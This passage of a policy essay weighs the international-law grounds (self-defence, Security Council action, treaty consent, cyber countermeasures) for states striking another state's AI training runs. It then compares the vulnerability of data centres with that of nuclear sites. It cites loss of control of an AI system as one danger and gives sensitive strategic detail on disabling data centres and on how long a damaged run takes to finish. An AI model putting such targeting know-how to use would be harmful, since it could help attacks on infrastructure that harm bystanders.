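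The first exception is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". The Court held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A training run is a computation on the state's own territory, so it would not qualify. Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. They often cite US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Even on the last day of a training run, an attack using the model would usually depend on what somebody later decided to do with it.

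Some lawyers would ask instead whether striking now is the last chance to prevent the attack. That test suits AI better, because nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. It would also justify bombing almost any weapons programme shortly before completion, which governments have been reluctant to accept. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak in 1981 as a clear violation of the Charter. Governments said much less about the attack on Syria in 2007.

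In June 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it had bombed Iran in collective self-defence with Israel. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that neither the United States nor Israel had presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. The association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* reports that Iran and the United States had been negotiating until the attack. Governments may have become more tolerant of preventive force since 1981, but a few disputed cases do not change the UN Charter.

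Self-defence is even harder to argue if the danger is that a developer will lose control of its system, because the defiant state would be reckless but would not be attacking anyone. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers, but that plea does not excuse aggression.

The second exception is authorisation by the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can find that something is a "threat to the peace" and order sanctions or permit force, even if no attack has happened. The Council has applied the phrase to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in 2014 to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could apply the same phrase to a dangerous training run. But the veto rules out action against a permanent member and probably against a close ally of one.

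A compute treaty can't create a third exception to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Members of the draft treaty would agree in advance to tolerate Protective Actions, including military strikes, but Article 103 of the Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties. A government that carried out a strike could argue that the target had consented by joining the treaty, but the target would presumably respond that it had withdrawn its consent.

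Cyber sabotage is easier to justify legally. An operation that deletes a half-trained model without damaging anything physical probably doesn't count as a use of force, while malware that sets the building on fire would be much closer to a bombing. If the target had broken the treaty, an injured state might be able to justify deleting the model as a countermeasure, although deleting the only copy would be hard to reconcile with the rule that countermeasures should be reversible.

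### Data centres compared with nuclear sites

Large data centres are easier to attack than most enrichment plants. They usually stand above ground and depend on transformers, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. An attacker could stop the chips without destroying them by cutting off the power, though backup generators might keep some running. A data centre also contains no uranium or spent fuel, so an attack is less dangerous to people nearby and therefore more tempting. Data centres that draw power from a nuclear plant are an exception. The IAEA (2026) reports that a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates in May 2026, and that the plant then needed diesel generators for backup power.

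An attack on a data centre may still harm its neighbours in other ways. Unlike Iran's enrichment plants, a commercial data centre may run hospital software and process bank payments, and its customers may live in the attacker's own country.

Most AI developers would find it much harder than a nuclear programme would to replace what an attack destroys. North Korea copied published designs for British reactors and a Belgian reprocessing plant, and Iran makes its own centrifuges. But a country without advanced chip factories would have to buy new chips abroad, so an attack followed by a chip embargo could set it back by years. This is the best reason to think force might achieve more against AI than it has against nuclear programmes.

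Even a heavily damaging attack might come too late to stop a training run. If it destroyed 80,000 of a violator's 100,000 H100s on day 20 of a 29-day run, the remaining 20,000 could finish the run from a saved copy in 45 days. The attackers would have to find those chips within that time, probably without inspectors in the country. Iran's missing uranium shows how hard it is to find material that a state has moved, and a hard drive holding the saved copy would be far harder to find than 440 kilograms of uranium.

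Timing also makes diplomacy harder. The first North Korean crisis lasted more than a year, long enough for Carter's visit and a negotiated freeze. A large training run could finish before talks even began. If governments want to offer the violator a way out, they have to prepare the offer beforehand, along with the sanctions and any plans for attack.

Military force is hardest to use against the countries that have the most chips. The states Israel attacked had no nuclear weapons, and no country has tried to destroy a rival's nuclear programme by bombing it once the rival had a working arsenal. The United States and China already have nuclear arsenals, so anyone who struck their data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, the same risk that has protected North Korea since it built its bombs.
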